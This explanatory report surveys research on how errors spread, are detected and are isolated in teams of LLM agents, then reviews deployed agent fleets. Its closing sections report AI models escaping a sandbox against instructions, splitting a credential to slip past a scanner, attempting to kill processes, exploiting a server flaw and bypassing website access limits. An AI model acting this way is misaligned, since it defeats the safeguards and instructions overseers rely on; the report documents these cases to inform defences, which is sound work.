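Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single false statement through teams of agents built with six common frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. After each message, they recorded which agents repeated or relied on the statement, not counting those that rejected it.

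In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. A reviewer that shares the author's false premise can check the work carefully and still find nothing wrong. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. Where all agents could read each other's messages, it had reached almost every agent by the third message.

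Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model similar to those for infectious diseases. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t, then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Π(1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

The product Π runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes it on, and δ is the chance that an agent with the error drops it in a given round. For teams in which every agent reads every other agent's messages, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads a message from one colleague with the error has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round, rising to 60% with two such colleagues and 75% with three. The chance of dropping the error in a round is only 2.5%.

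A small error grows at first if β · ρ > δ, where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how densely the agents are connected. If each agent reads three others, ρ is 3 and β · ρ is 1.11, more than 40 times δ. If a company added fact checks that made agents drop the error half the time (δ = 0.5), it would still have to reduce β from 0.37 to below 0.17, for example by keeping unverified claims out of messages, or let each agent read only one other.

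The condition does not cover strictly one-way chains, where ρ is zero and it predicts no growth. Xie and colleagues fitted a β of 0.92 for chains, which means that an error will probably pass from each agent to the next. The condition is useful for finding teams whose members reinforce each other's mistakes, but a team for which it predicts no growth may still deliver a wrong result.

#### Where the error enters

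In teams with a central manager, Xie and colleagues compared an error planted in the manager with one planted in a worker. The manager's error infected the whole team in both frameworks they tried. The worker's error had an infection rate of only 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other, because the other workers saw it only if the manager passed it on.

For a team with one manager and four workers, these figures imply an average infection rate of about 30% if each agent is equally likely to introduce the error. In a team where every agent reads every other agent's output, the error can spread from any of them. A manager therefore reduces the damage from random mistakes. But an attacker would target the manager, so a company that uses one should protect it far better than the workers. Gateways in an ADS filter messages in a similar way, but they apply fixed rules and do not base their own work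 on a message's claims.

An orchestrator's capability matters less than whether it is working from correct premises. In Kim and colleagues' centralized teams, strong workers with a weak orchestrator outperformed weak workers with a strong one, for all three model developers. A weak orchestrator can still pass good work along, but one working from a false premise includes it in every worker's instructions.

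#### Planted errors and spontaneous ones

The near-total spread depended on planting the false statement in the agents' instructions. Agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so an error there carries more authority than most mistakes. When Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it affected the team's final result in at most about one run in eight, except for one combination of framework and task, where it did so in almost half the runs.

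Harmful claims that the researchers had disguised as legitimate were much more successful than plain ones. The disguised claims corrupted the final result in most runs in five frameworks, and in roughly a third to a half of runs in the sixth. This difference suggests that agents do filter what they read, but judge it partly by how official it looks.

Spontaneous errors can even fade. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. The agents answered questions on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all previous answers and wrote an improved version. In the chains of three, the score for hallucination (unsupported or false content) fell from 0.422 to 0.272, on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

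The two trends don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different measurements. The hallucination score combines each claim's similarity to a list of reference facts with an LLM judge's assessment, so it is not the percentage of false claims. Later agents may have lowered the score by dropping or softening unusual claims, some of which were true. A chain of agents reviewing invoices could produce reports that sound more careful but omit the one odd detail that indicated fraud.

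These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. An agent improving a text on a well-known subject can check a doubtful claim against what its model learned in training, but that training does not cover where the agent's company currently keeps its data. Errors about internal matters are therefore likely to be harder for agents to correct, and a fleet would need to check such claims against an outside record.

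The tests were also too short for real-world consequences to reveal the agents' errors. If an office agent accepts a false bank account number, the payment may bounce the next day and expose the mistake. But an error that causes no visible trouble has much longer to spread in a fleet that runs for months.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of delaying a correction by counting "polluted rounds", rounds in which agents produced text based on the error before somebody corrected it. There were on average 1.0 polluted rounds when the correction came at message 2, 2.9 when it came at message 4, and 3.9 when it came at message 6. This count would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly, so it indicates how much work may need redoing but not whether agents resist correction.

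### Agents that have to agree

Since errors spread when agents trust each other, several research teams have tried the methods computer scientists developed for handling arbitrary faults. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested whether LLMs can reach agreement by conversation alone. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents exchanged proposals for a number until they settled on one. The agents didn't prefer any particular number, so they had no reason to disagree.

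The agents still often failed to agree. Larger groups reached agreement more slowly and less often, and merely mentioning that some agents might be dishonest made agreement less likely. A single agent that tried to disrupt the process made the success rate collapse. The agents ran on two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger one did better, and today's strongest models might do much better still. Whether or not they do, a company can use an ordinary program to count votes, and the agents' arguments won't affect the count.

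The difficult part of combining agents' answers is deciding how much each one should count. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticises an earlier method that gives more weight to confident agents, because a faulty agent can claim to be certain. In its own method, the receiver assesses how far to trust each answer, much as every ADS receiver has its own voter. The method builds on an established procedure in which each participant ignores the most extreme values from its neighbours and averages the rest. This procedure defends well against a few wild answers, but if most agents share a mistake, the correct answer may be among the extremes it discards.

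Many agreement methods also rely on a leader to propose an answer. This wastes time when the leader is faulty, and even a sound leader may propose a mediocre answer that enough agents accept. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system with no leader. Worker agents all answer the question, and evaluator agents score every answer. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, a kind of average that a few false scores cannot move far, and selects the answer with the best combined score.

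This leaderless method chose more accurate answers than voting on a leader's proposal, and it needed only one round of communication among the evaluators, however many agents were faulty. The accuracy advantage is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison relied on assumptions about how good the leaders' proposals would be. With 11 workers, for example, a leader was assumed to propose the fourth-best answer when two thirds of the votes were needed, and the sixth-best when a simple majority was enough. Real leaders might do better or worse. The method withstood six faulty agents, its theoretical limit in that test, but only if the non-faulty workers' answers were good enough for the evaluators to recognise.

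#### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes having 2f + 1 agents vote on business tasks to overcome f errors, so that five agents can tolerate two errors. The usual bound for arbitrary faults, 3f + 1, would require seven agents. The proposal treats a model's mistake like a computer crash, although a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Five votes are still enough if one reliable program counts them and no more than two are wrong. Whether more than two are wrong depends on how often the models make mistakes together.

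*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that different models' errors are correlated. The correlation was stronger between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models, which suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This partly answers whether programs written by different LLMs would fail more independently than those written by Knight and Leveson's students. Choosing a model from another developer helps, but the most accurate models also tend to make the most similar mistakes.

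In the common-cause model, β depends on how often two models are both wrong, whereas these measurements record how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they cannot be used directly to set β. A company can measure how often both are wrong on its own tasks. Suppose two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and both are wrong on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4%, so β is about 0.43. If seven such models vote, the majority is wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent. Adding more models would never bring the figure below 8.6%.

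Mixing models can also lower performance. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the strong model. Decentralized mixed teams gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger members. A company that wants variety can limit this loss by giving the work to its best model and using another developer's model only to check it.

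## Experiments on finding and isolating faulty agents

An autonomous decentralized system (ADS) detects a fault, isolates the faulty part and keeps running. In tests, a team of AI agents has isolated failing members and kept working with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when the failing members' work became much worse than the other agents'. Subtler failures are harder to detect. Even a leading method for finding the step that caused a failure is wrong in 45% to 71% of cases, and monitors that look for unnoticed failures would raise mostly false alarms where failures are rare.

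### Which agent caused the failure?

Failure attribution means using the record of a failed run to work out which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which stop with an error message at the point of failure. An agent can make a bad decision early and continue normally, and the consequences appear many steps later.

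The standard test is Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. It contains 126 runs by teams that an algorithm assembled and 58 by teams that people designed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that the best of the first three methods tried on Who&When found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases.

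In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) improved on this by having an LLM turn the log into a graph, in which arrows show where later work reused something from earlier work. A second LLM agent then starts at a suspicious point and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm in the original log that the error came from there.

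With Claude Opus 5, this method identified the right step in 55.2% of the runs by algorithm-assembled teams and the right agent in 71.2%. For the teams that people designed, the figures were 29.3% and 63.8%. Much of the benefit came from having software group consecutive steps by the same agent. That change alone raised the older Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the algorithm-assembled teams from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only about two points from it, so newer models seem to benefit less from a tidier log.

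High scores on such tests can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected failed runs of customer service agents and found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. Most of these agents had given up, and by convention the label marks the step where the agent gave up. They also replayed 596 failures to see whether any step had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 contained such a step, and on failures of this kind, blaming the last step did little better than chance.

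Who&When is less vulnerable to this problem. The best rule of this type scores about 16% on the algorithm-assembled teams and 12% on the others, so the results of Bakish and colleagues reflect real skill. But a failure may have several causes. In another collection that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% of 143 runs contained more than one marked error, with an average of four.

To isolate a faulty agent, a company only needs to know which agent it is. But if it switched off whichever agent the method blamed after a single failure, it would switch off the wrong one about a third of the time.

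#### What the logs leave out

Logs omit some causes of failure. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. One reason, according to Shah and Kathrotia, is that the software around the model condenses an agent's history when it grows too long. In one set of tests, the condensed versions kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

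If a manager tells an office agent never to pay a supplier before delivery, and the software leaves this instruction out when it summarizes earlier information, the log will show that the agent paid too early but not that it had lost the instruction. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording the input and output whenever the software condenses, stores or restores information. They planted faults in 240 test runs and report that they could find causes using these records that ordinary logs had missed.

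### Failures without an error message

Attributing a failure to an agent can start only once somebody knows that the run has failed. In a silent failure, the agent leaves the task unfinished or gets it wrong, but raises no error and gives a fluent answer. ADS computers detect late, missing or damaged messages, so they would miss this failure because the answer arrives on time and intact.

Naagarajan and Streif looked for signs of silent failure in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded these numbers at every step, just before the agent acted. From runs known to have succeeded, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number, and then scored each step of a new run:

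z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of activations at that step and d is the number of activations. The score measures how unusual the model's internal state is compared with successful runs. A run's score is the score of its most unusual step. The method requires no examples of failure.

The table compares this signal with others on 660 runs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

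| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Verdict of an LLM judge | 0.43 |

The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Both successful and abandoned runs can end with a polite handover to a human, so the text alone is weak evidence of the outcome. Activations were the best signal, but their AUROC fell to 0.62 when Naagarajan and Streif excluded every run in which a tool had reported an error. Silent failures, those with no reported tool error, were therefore hard to detect by any method.

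When failures are rare, most of the monitor's alarms are false, as in the fleet of 1,000 agents. If the monitor is allowed to flag 10% of successful runs and 1% of all runs fail, it catches about six failures in ten, but only 6% of the runs it flags have failed. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

The agents in the main test ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that completed only about a tenth of the tasks, so the figures may not apply to current models. A company using the monitor needs access to the model's activations, which commercial model providers generally do not offer, and must recalibrate the monitor whenever it changes the agent.

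### A team that reroutes work around weak agents

Judging an agent on many tasks is more reliable than judging it on one. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team without a central coordinator in which agents review each other's work and gradually stop using any that become unreliable. The design targets "gray failures", in which an agent still replies promptly and in the right format but does its job less well. Outdated memory, a faulty tool or a change in the underlying model can cause this. The "keep alive" messages of an ADS would not reveal such failures.

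Each agent has an LLM that does the work and a controller that follows fixed rules, much like the ACP in an ADS. Agents have different abilities, and each controller tracks its distance, in links, to the nearest agent with each ability. It takes the shortest distance that a neighbour reports and adds one, so it needs no map of the network. A task starts at a random agent, which does what it can and sends the rest towards an agent with an ability the task still needs.

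MeshHeal protects the current task first, because it takes time to establish that an agent has become unreliable:

1. A neighbour with the same ability scores each output three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median counts.
2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores are almost as far apart as the scale allows, two reviewers examine the output. They score it separately, exchange explanations and score it again.
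3. If their average is above 0.40, the team uses the output. Otherwise the reviewers write corrections, and one agent combines these into a replacement.
4. The low score stays on the record of the agent that produced the original output.

Over a longer period, the controllers use these records to decide who gets work. Suppose an invoice agent scores 0.25 on a type of task for which its neighbours have recently averaged 0.85. Its shortfall is 0.60. The system averages the agent's last eight shortfalls and calculates

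z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

where x is the agent's average shortfall, m is the median of its normal neighbours' average shortfalls, and p is their 25th percentile. Dividing by the neighbours' spread allows the same thresholds to work for models whose scores naturally vary more.

When z reaches 1.2, the agent becomes "watched", and two reviewers check everything it produces. When z is at least 2 twice in a row, the agent becomes "isolated". Its neighbours then treat it as having no abilities and recalculate their routes, although its controller still passes messages on. If the invoice agent had no earlier shortfalls and keeps scoring 0.25 while its neighbours stay close to zero, z rises from 0.75 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The agent is watched after the second bad result and isolated after the fourth.

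An isolated agent gets no ordinary work, so it could not otherwise show that it has recovered. MeshHeal therefore makes it eligible for a trial task after every ten tasks, and two reviewers check the trial. The agent returns to watched status if z falls below 2, and to normal if z later falls below 1.2.

#### What MeshHeal gained

Chen and colleagues tested a team of six agents on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge questions. Halfway through, they secretly switched two of the agents from gpt-oss-120b to the far weaker Llama 3.2 1B.

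| Method | Accuracy, all agents healthy | Accuracy, two agents degraded | Tokens per task after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and a vote) | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC (three teams and a majority) | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS (routing by reputation) | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet (routing by past results) | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
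| AutoGen (central manager) | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Chen and colleagues made one of the degraded agents AutoGen's manager, so AutoGen's large drop is not a fair measure of central management. The comparison with Symphony is more informative. MeshHeal was about three percentage points more accurate than Symphony and used less than half as many tokens. In a second test, in which the agents failed and recovered at different times, the accuracies were almost equal at 81.2% and 80.6%. MeshHeal's lower token use is therefore a more dependable advantage than its higher accuracy.

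MeshHeal isolated the two agents in that test after 8 and 12 tasks on average. Once their original model was restored, they took about 45 tasks to return to normal work. Replacing bad outputs also helped. In a check of 64 answers, it corrected 15 of the 32 wrong ones and made one of the 32 right ones wrong.

MeshHeal also worked with 576 agents, each connected to only about five others. It isolated all the degraded agents, which made up a third of the total. This is good evidence that agents can detect and route around a failing neighbour using only local information, as ADS subsystems do.

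But the fault in the main tests was easy to see. Reviewers gave healthy agents an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. An agent that makes one expensive mistake in every 500 invoices would hardly affect an average of eight scores.

Comparing agents with their peers also cannot reveal a common-mode failure. If a provider weakens the model behind the whole fleet, all the agents' scores fall together, so their shortfalls relative to one another stay near zero. A fixed minimum score could detect some of these failures, but in one test with a different pair of models it isolated all four healthy agents.

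#### Bringing an agent back

In MeshHeal's tests, an agent was healthy again as soon as it had its original model back. Recovery can be harder when the agent has already acted on an error. Shah and Kathrotia point out that deleting the faulty steps from the agent's history does not restore a file the agent changed or recall a message it sent.

Traces can also remain in the server that runs the model, which may save time by keeping intermediate results from text it has already processed. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, stored results from an abandoned line of work changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. Rebuilding the stored results solved the problem every time. A restarted ADS controller can read its current state from the machines it controls, but an operator restarting an agent has to make sure that the old state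 is gone.

### Checking handovers against a contract

MeshHeal relies on LLMs to judge other LLMs. A fixed program can instead check whatever its operators can state as exact rules, as the validator for process plants does. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested such a program at the points where one agent passes work to another. Maat is a commercial product, and Elina works for the company that makes it.

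The operator first writes a contract that sets rules for the workflow, such as price limits, approved suppliers and required fields. When an agent finishes its part, Maat checks the result against the contract before the next agent receives it. In a demonstration, a pricing agent gave a customer a 40% discount although the contract allowed only 10%. The arithmetic was correct and the message was well formed, but Maat rejected it before the invoicing agent could use it.

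Maat has seven groups of checks, which Elina calls gates. Four examine the overall plan, the contents of each handover, whether an agent stays within its role, and whether details such as names and prices match earlier handovers. The other three monitor the agents' health, adjust how thorough the checks are, and cut off an agent that fails repeatedly (a "circuit breaker"). In addition to these gates, Maat applies rules for a particular business, such as the maximum insurance payout.

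Elina ran 522 trials in six simulated workflows of 6 to 15 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5. The trials planted wrong information in data that the agents trusted. In one insurance case, Maat stopped the agents from paying €1,310 when the contract allowed €810.

#### A third of the alarms were false

The first version of the paper reported better results with Maat in all six workflows. Elina then discovered that the scoring programs for three of them had counted every early halt as a success, whether or not anything was wrong. A review of all 94 halts by hand gave a different picture:

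| Reason for the halt | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted error | 45 |
| Genuine error that nobody had planted | 13 |
| Case that really needed a person | 1 |
| False alarm on correct work | 35 |

The circuit breaker was involved in 22 of the 35 false alarms. It kept a record of failures from earlier trials and switched the checks to their strictest level. At that level, Maat required a source for each piece of information but checked only one place for sources, so it rejected agents that had given theirs elsewhere. Eight more false alarms occurred because Maat treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing data.

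In runs without unjustified halts, Maat raised the quality score by 8% to 29% in five workflows and by less than 1% in software development. But if those halts count as failed work, the agents did worse with Maat than without it in four of the six workflows. The figures that exclude the halts show what a well-configured version might achieve, though the hospital result rests on only 9 of 25 pairs of runs. For a company that installs such a program without first testing its rules, the figures that count halts as failures are a better guide.

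A program that follows fixed instructions makes the same mistake every time, which helps engineers find the cause. Elina repaired the faulty checks and tested them on the saved outputs, but had not yet repeated the live trials.

Maat also does less than an ADS to keep work going. When Maat blocks a result, it stops the chain or sends the case to a person, whereas a signalling program substitutes a safe default value and continues. MeshHeal supplies a replacement result, but another LLM writes it.

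### Corrections that arrive late

Checking takes time, and the other agents may meanwhile act on an unverified claim. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses control theory to calculate when late correction makes a group less stable. In the simplest limiting case of the model,

x(t+1) = x(t) − β · x(t−δ)

where x is the error, t counts the rounds of discussion, β is the strength of the correction and δ is the number of rounds by which the checker's information is out of date.

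Suppose a team of agents plans to order 10 units too many, and each round its checker subtracts a fraction β of the error from two rounds earlier. With β = 0.8, the checker subtracts 8 units in each of the first three rounds, because it is still using the original error of 10. The error goes from 10 to 2, −6 and −14, and later rises above 21. With β = 0.3, the team overshoots by only 2.6 units and the error then shrinks toward zero.

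The error dies away only if β is below 2 · sin(π / (4δ + 2)), which gives these limits:

| Delay in rounds | Strongest stable correction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

A slow checker therefore has to correct more gently. This result is exact for the model, but it doesn't establish that groups of LLMs behave the same way. In one experiment, a program calculated corrections for eight numerical questions, and the agents had instructions to follow them. When the corrections came five rounds late, the agents' estimates swung clearly to both sides of the true value in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the LLM, compared with at most 4% when correction was immediate. The agents thus reproduced the instability of the program steering them.

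A larger experiment with 400 factual questions used an LLM as the checker and gave no clear result. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always repeated wrong answers. On one set of questions, 59.8% of answers were correct with immediate checking and 61.2% with a delay of five rounds. On the other set, the figures were 78.1% and 79.1%. These differences could easily be due to chance. The agents also declined to answer so often that Itkin could not determine whether delay made their answers more or less stable.

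Itkin published the first version in June as *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* and gave it a more cautious title in September. The caution is justified for facts, because a late correction to a supplier's account number is usually still correct when it arrives. A late instruction to order eight units fewer may no longer be right, so delay is probably more dangerous where agents keep adjusting a quantity, such as their stock or the load on a shared database.

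#### Where to put the correctors

Itkin also proposes a method for choosing which agents should receive a corrector when a company can afford only a few. The method places correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances push the group from the truth. The total reduction is at least 63% of the greatest possible.

Itkin's example has three groups of five agents, with a single link from each group to the next. Eight correctors placed by this method reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3, compared with an average of 2.5 for random placement and 2.9 for choosing the agents with the most connections. The method put one corrector in each group before giving any group a second. This suggests spreading monitors across a fleet rather than concentrating them on its most connected agents, but Itkin has tested the method only in calculations, not on LLM agents.

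### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers can measure how well a team detects a fault only if they know what the fault is, so many plant it themselves, a method called fault injection. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Software replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts one error. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the collection covers 18 types of error and keeps only the runs that the inserted error caused to fail.

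This method identifies the cause much more reliably than a person's judgement after the event. It also discards every case in which the team succeeded despite the error, so the collection, like press reports of railway failures, cannot show how often a system survives a fault.

Planted faults can also help train specialised detectors. *AgenTracer* used them with replayed runs to train an 8-billion-parameter model, which outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on Who&When. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved a model of similar size together with the software around it. On Who&When Pro, the resulting system named the responsible agent 4.4 percentage points more often than the larger Qwen3.8-Max. A company may therefore be able to run its own small detector instead of sending every log to an expensive model.

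The experiments covered a limited range of faults:

| Source | Fault | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Naagarajan and Streif | Agents give up, take a harmful action or answer wrongly | Arose by itself |
| Chen and colleagues | A weak model replaces a strong one | Planted |
| Elina | Wrong or altered data | Mostly planted |
| Itkin | Some agents keep repeating wrong answers | Planted |
| *Who&When Pro* | One of 18 types of error | Planted |

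Most of these experiments imitate accidents, and an agent that behaved well only while being watched would pass any test that relies on observing its behaviour.

Engineers use the ADS test mode to check whether a new program works before it takes control, and fault injection to check whether the rest of the system keeps working when one part fails. Operators of ordinary computer services sometimes break parts of a live system to test this, a practice called chaos engineering. The agent experiments used test tasks and simulated workflows, where mistakes do no harm.

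A company could combine the two approaches by sending a fake invoice, marked with a test flag, through its working fleet. The payment system would have to recognise the flag and refuse to pay, just as the machinery in a mill ignores test commands. Every other tool the agents can use would need the same protection, because an agent that finds the invoice suspicious might email the real supplier about it.

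Two of the systems already contain something close to an ADS test. MeshHeal's trial tasks give live work to an isolated agent under strict review, although the team uses the result if the reviewers approve it. Maat can run in a warning mode, in which it checks live work and records what it would have blocked, without blocking it. Elina recommends starting every new contract in this mode. A company that did so could discover, before delaying anyone's treatment, that its checks reject patients without allergies.

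## Reports from AI agent fleets in use

Companies have run hundreds of AI agents on a single software project for weeks. The agents made good progress when each had a separate job, but got in each other's way when they had to divide the work themselves or all faced the same problem. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents with internet access had got out of test environments or worked around limits on real websites. Some of these actions went unnoticed for months.

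### From equal agents to planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, wanted to know whether agents could finish projects that usually take a team of people months. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin explains that the company first gave all its agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Cursor added locks to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

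Cursor's agents held locks on a shared file too long or failed to release them, and some changed the file without taking a lock. Twenty agents worked at the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then replaced the locks with a system that let any agent read the file but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe changes. None took on the hard problems, and the project went for long periods without progress.

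The design that worked gives agents different roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completes the task it picks up without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Each new cycle starts fresh so that agents do not drift from the goal.

With this structure, hundreds of agents worked for nearly a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Another run took over three weeks to move Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another. The migrated code passed early automated checks but still needed careful review. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor also credits newer models, which stay coherent for much longer. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a later Cursor experiment that coordinated thousands of agents,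 with one root planner delegating to others.

Cursor's experience seems to be evidence against the ADS rule that no subsystem may direct another, but its agents of equal rank also shared a file, which broke the ADS rule against common files. An agent that failed while holding the file's lock could delay the rest.

The equal agents also had to decide who would do what. In an ADS, engineers assign the jobs in advance, so a controller in a steel mill doesn't have to choose which rollers to control. Cursor's planners do the work of those engineers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone has to assign the jobs, but weaker evidence that the workers need direction while doing them. Cursor even removed one central role, an integrator that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

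Lin does not report what happened when a planner was wrong or stopped working. Laboratory tests suggest that a planner's mistake would spread further than a worker's. The number of lines also does not measure how well the browser works.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller team that worked without a coordinator. Sixteen of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, though for one of them it relies on GCC, an existing compiler, for an early start-up stage.

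Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a separate container (an isolated environment). It claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes and removed its claim. A new session then started in a fresh container.

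Giving the agents equal status probably worked better here than at Cursor because the compiler came with hundreds of separate tests. Each failing test was a separate job, so the agents did not have to agree on how to divide the project. Git also enforced the agents' claims on tasks, whereas Cursor's agents could bypass their locks. But the two teams used different models and built different things, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered most.

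The arrangement stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because this was one large task instead of hundreds of small ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, which was known to compile the kernel correctly. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. Suppose an agent's test leaves 64 files to the new compiler and the kernel then fails. The agent gives 32 of those files back to GCC. If the kernel now works, the bug shows up in one of those 32, and otherwise in one of the other 32. By halving the group each time, the agent finds a single miscompiled file in six steps. Other agents start with different files, so they usually find different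 bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these took further tests.

Agents running on another model would probably have met the same bug, because the kernel could not work until somebody fixed it, so this was not a common-mode failure. Carlini had to change the task rather than the agents. The solution depended on a correct answer to compare against, and a company rarely has a second, reliable version of the work it wants its office agents to do.

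Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped changes from damaging working code. He still warned that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, an outside compiler specialist, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

One agent accidentally ended its own session by running a command that killed every shell in its container. The damage stayed small because the container held nothing else. The agents also had no internet access, so their mistakes could not reach anyone outside the project.

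### An hour to find a way out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. During one test, the model improved a method for training small language models. It was instructed to post the result only to Slack, the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked the submission, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it, where earlier models had given up.

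OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. One of those entries came from a separate test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had read the submission and built on it. The leak did little harm because it revealed only a useful technique, but confidential customer data would have been just as hard to take back.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole credential never passed through the scanner. The model wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Checking each action separately could approve every step and miss their combined effect.

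OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was an attempt to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It failed only because the command timed out, so the low rating reflects the outcome rather than the harm the command could have done.

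### Actions on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of action that Claude had taken during tests and work inside the company. Some involved websites run by US government agencies. A company that runs its own agents could guard against each kind with a fairly simple rule outside the model:

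| What Claude did | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Allow connections only to approved sites |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Require a person's approval before any form is sent |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | Stop requests to a site once it has refused access |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool | Block such services |

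None of these rules requires judging the agent's intentions. The first would have the widest effect, but it would make the agent much less useful for research because nobody can approve in advance every site that might hold the answer.

Anthropic notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could be confident of controlling its agents. Like disconnecting Tokyo's ticket gates from their server in 2007, this measure takes effect everywhere at once, including on agents with undiscovered faults. The disconnected gates could still let passengers through, but tests of how agents behave on the live web cannot run without internet access.

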